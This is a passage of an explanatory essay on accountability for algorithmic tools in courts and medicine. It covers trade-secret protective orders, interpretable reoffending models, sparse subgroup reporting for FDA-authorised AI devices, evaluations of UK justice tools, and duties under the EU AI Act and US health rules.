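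Wexler answers the commercial argument by pointing to protective orders, which let defence experts examine a secret but not pass it on. Civil courts routinely use these orders, and experts working under one found the undisclosed rule in New York's DNA software. STRmix, TrueAllele's main rival, lets defendants see its code on these terms and claims 54% of the US market. HunchLab, a competitor of the policing company PredPol, uses open code and discloses all its inputs.

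These examples make financial ruin seem unlikely, though an expert who works for a competitor could break the order. Wexler accepts that some methods, such as selecting taxpayers for audits, have to stay secret to work. But a person can do little to manipulate a score based mainly on their past.

A protective order helps only a defendant who has a lawyer and can find an expert. Rudin and colleagues would rather have courts use models that anyone can read. Their example of a complete model predicts a new arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. They do not recommend this rule, but a reader can see at once what to object to. It predicts a new arrest for a 20-year-old man with no record but not for a woman of the same age with no record.

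Critics of secret, complex models argue that secrecy and complexity bring no clear gain in accuracy in predicting reoffending. The evidence supports them: a regression using two facts about each defendant was about as accurate as COMPAS. This evidence does not extend to X-rays, because no short rule about pixels can replace an image network. A readable model can also stay biased for years without anyone changing it, as the kidney formula did.

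An insider may have to expose a developer who deliberately chose skewed training cases, because neither readable models nor protective orders would do so. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal 2026, first published in 2019) proposes stronger protection for whistleblowers, along with codes of conduct and impact statements, because Katyal expects little from legislators. Whistleblowing works only if an employee recognizes the bias and is willing to take the risk of reporting it.

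### Why patients rarely find out

A convicted defendant knows that a court has made a decision about him, and he has a lawyer and can appeal, whereas a patient may not know that a decision was made. Suppose the network that reads the coughing woman's chest X-ray scores women slightly too low and gives her 0.28, just below the clinic's threshold for moving her film up the reading list. Nobody has refused her anything, and if a radiologist then overlooks the tumour, the clinic will tell her that the scan was clear. When another doctor finds the cancer a year later, the delay will look like bad luck or one person's mistake.

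Her medical record might not contain the 0.28, and she could learn little from the number even if it did. To suspect bias, she would need to know how often the network misses tumours in women and in men. Only the developer, or a hospital that has tested the network on many patients, can tell her that.

### What developers publish about their devices

The public record on US medical devices rarely contains such figures. RAPS (2025), an organization for regulatory professionals, reports that Siontis and colleagues examined about 900 FDA-authorized AI devices. Developers had reported a clinical performance study for 56% of them. Of those studies, 28.7% gave information on subgroups by sex and 23.2% by age, or about 16% and 13% of all the devices.

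Race is reported even less often, appearing in only 3.6% of authorization summaries in earlier research cited by BlackDoctor's *AI Medical Devices Are Moving Faster Than Clinical Validation*. Probably even fewer summaries include accuracy by race, since a summary can include the number of Black patients in a study without including how well the device worked for them.

Newer research has found other gaps. Nearly 60% of the official statements of what a device is for omit patients' ages, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *Pediatric AI devices remain rare, face longer FDA review* (2026). Researchers could find no information about the training or validation data for 12 of 24 devices used in dementia care, according to OPEN MINDS's *Half of 24 FDA-Cleared Clinical AI or Machine Learning Devices for Dementia*.

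The largest recent count covers 1,357 devices authorized by December 2025. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues found that researchers had evaluated only three of them for clinical effectiveness, according to HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026). Trials also exclude many patients on whom hospitals will use the devices. A third of the radiology trials excluded pregnant women, and almost all trials excluded children, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*.

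The FDA may hold unpublished evidence, so these figures do not prove that the devices are untested or unfair. But a patient, or a hospital choosing between two products, cannot use confidential evidence.

### Justice tools in the UK

Public evidence is also scarce for software in the British justice system. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), a review for the charitable Nuffield Foundation, identified 45 tools in use or in development, mostly for administrative, civil and family matters. Seven had a public evaluation, 37 had none, and one evaluation was in progress. Of the 27 tools already in live use, 22 had no public evaluation. Government bodies carried out three of the seven evaluations, on tools that government had developed, and a vendor commissioned another.

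The evaluations mostly measured whether the tools saved staff time and did narrow tasks well. Sargeant found no study of what happened to people whose cases went through an AI-assisted process in the UK. No evaluation had tested whether human oversight works, though officials usually name it as the main safeguard. For 18 of the tools, the developers did not make clear whether a person reviews the output.

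The review largely leaves out criminal justice, where a faulty output can deprive someone of their liberty. A separate project led by Northumbria University counted 70 AI tools in use, being tested or under development in criminal justice in England and Wales. Many of these tools only transcribe hearings or schedule cases, and some of the missing evaluations may exist in private.

### Legal duties in Europe

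The EU AI Act of 2024 classes several kinds of software as high-risk, including tools that assess the risk of reoffending for police or prisons, tools that help judges apply the law, systems for emergency triage, and most diagnostic software that needs outside approval as a medical device. Article 10 requires their developers to use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to correct them.

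In a case like Ewert's, Article 10 would require the developer to ask before the tool's release whether the data included enough Indigenous people. It would not have helped Rodríguez, because the error in his case was on his own form, not in the training data. Article 86 is closer to what he needed, because it gives people a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects them. That right covers reoffending scores and emergency triage, but not software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, so the woman with the X-ray could not use it.

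The Act also does not cover rules written entirely by people, such as the points system that US immigration officials altered in 2017.

Since February 2, 2025, the EU AI Act has banned predictions of crime based only on profiling or personality traits. The Act originally set most high-risk duties to start on August 2, 2026, for justice and emergency triage, and on August 2, 2027, for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, respectively. Whether the justice and triage duties already apply depends on whether the postponement was adopted, so anyone relying on either set of duties needs to check the dates in the Act's current consolidated text.

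### Legal duties in the United States

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule explicitly extended this prohibition to decision tools. From May 1, 2025, it required providers and insurers to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, sex, age or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. A hospital following this rule would have found the race term in the old kidney formula. It could easily have missed the problem with Optum's spending model, which did not use race, by listing the model as one that uses age and not investigating further.

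Under another 2024 rule, developers of certified electronic records software had to let users see, from January 2025, how the predictive tools they supplied had been trained and tested, including any checks for fairness. A hospital would have learned from honest disclosure of this kind that a model predicted spending rather than illness. The rule also requires the software to show who funded certain alerts. Doctors who saw Practice Fusion's opioid menu did not know who had funded it. The information goes to the software's users, so patients would still depend on their doctors to look at it and tell them.

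In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing the disclosure requirements for predictive tools. In November 2026, Runquist wrote that federal requirements were being narrowed and offered hospitals sample contract clauses for demanding transparency directly from vendors. For medical devices, FDA guidance from 2025 suggests that developers report demographic data or justify leaving them out, according to OPEN MINDS, but the guidance is not binding.

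These health rules do not apply to courts, and the limits set in Loomis's case bind only Wisconsin courts. A 2019 Idaho law goes much further for scores used before trial. It opens the records used to build and validate a tool to public inspection, lets defendants see all the calculations behind their own scores, and prevents developers from using trade secrecy to block access in court. A similar law for parole in New York would have let Rodríguez see the weight of question 19 without asking other prisoners for their results. It would not have given Ewert the test he needed, because such a law opens only existing records.
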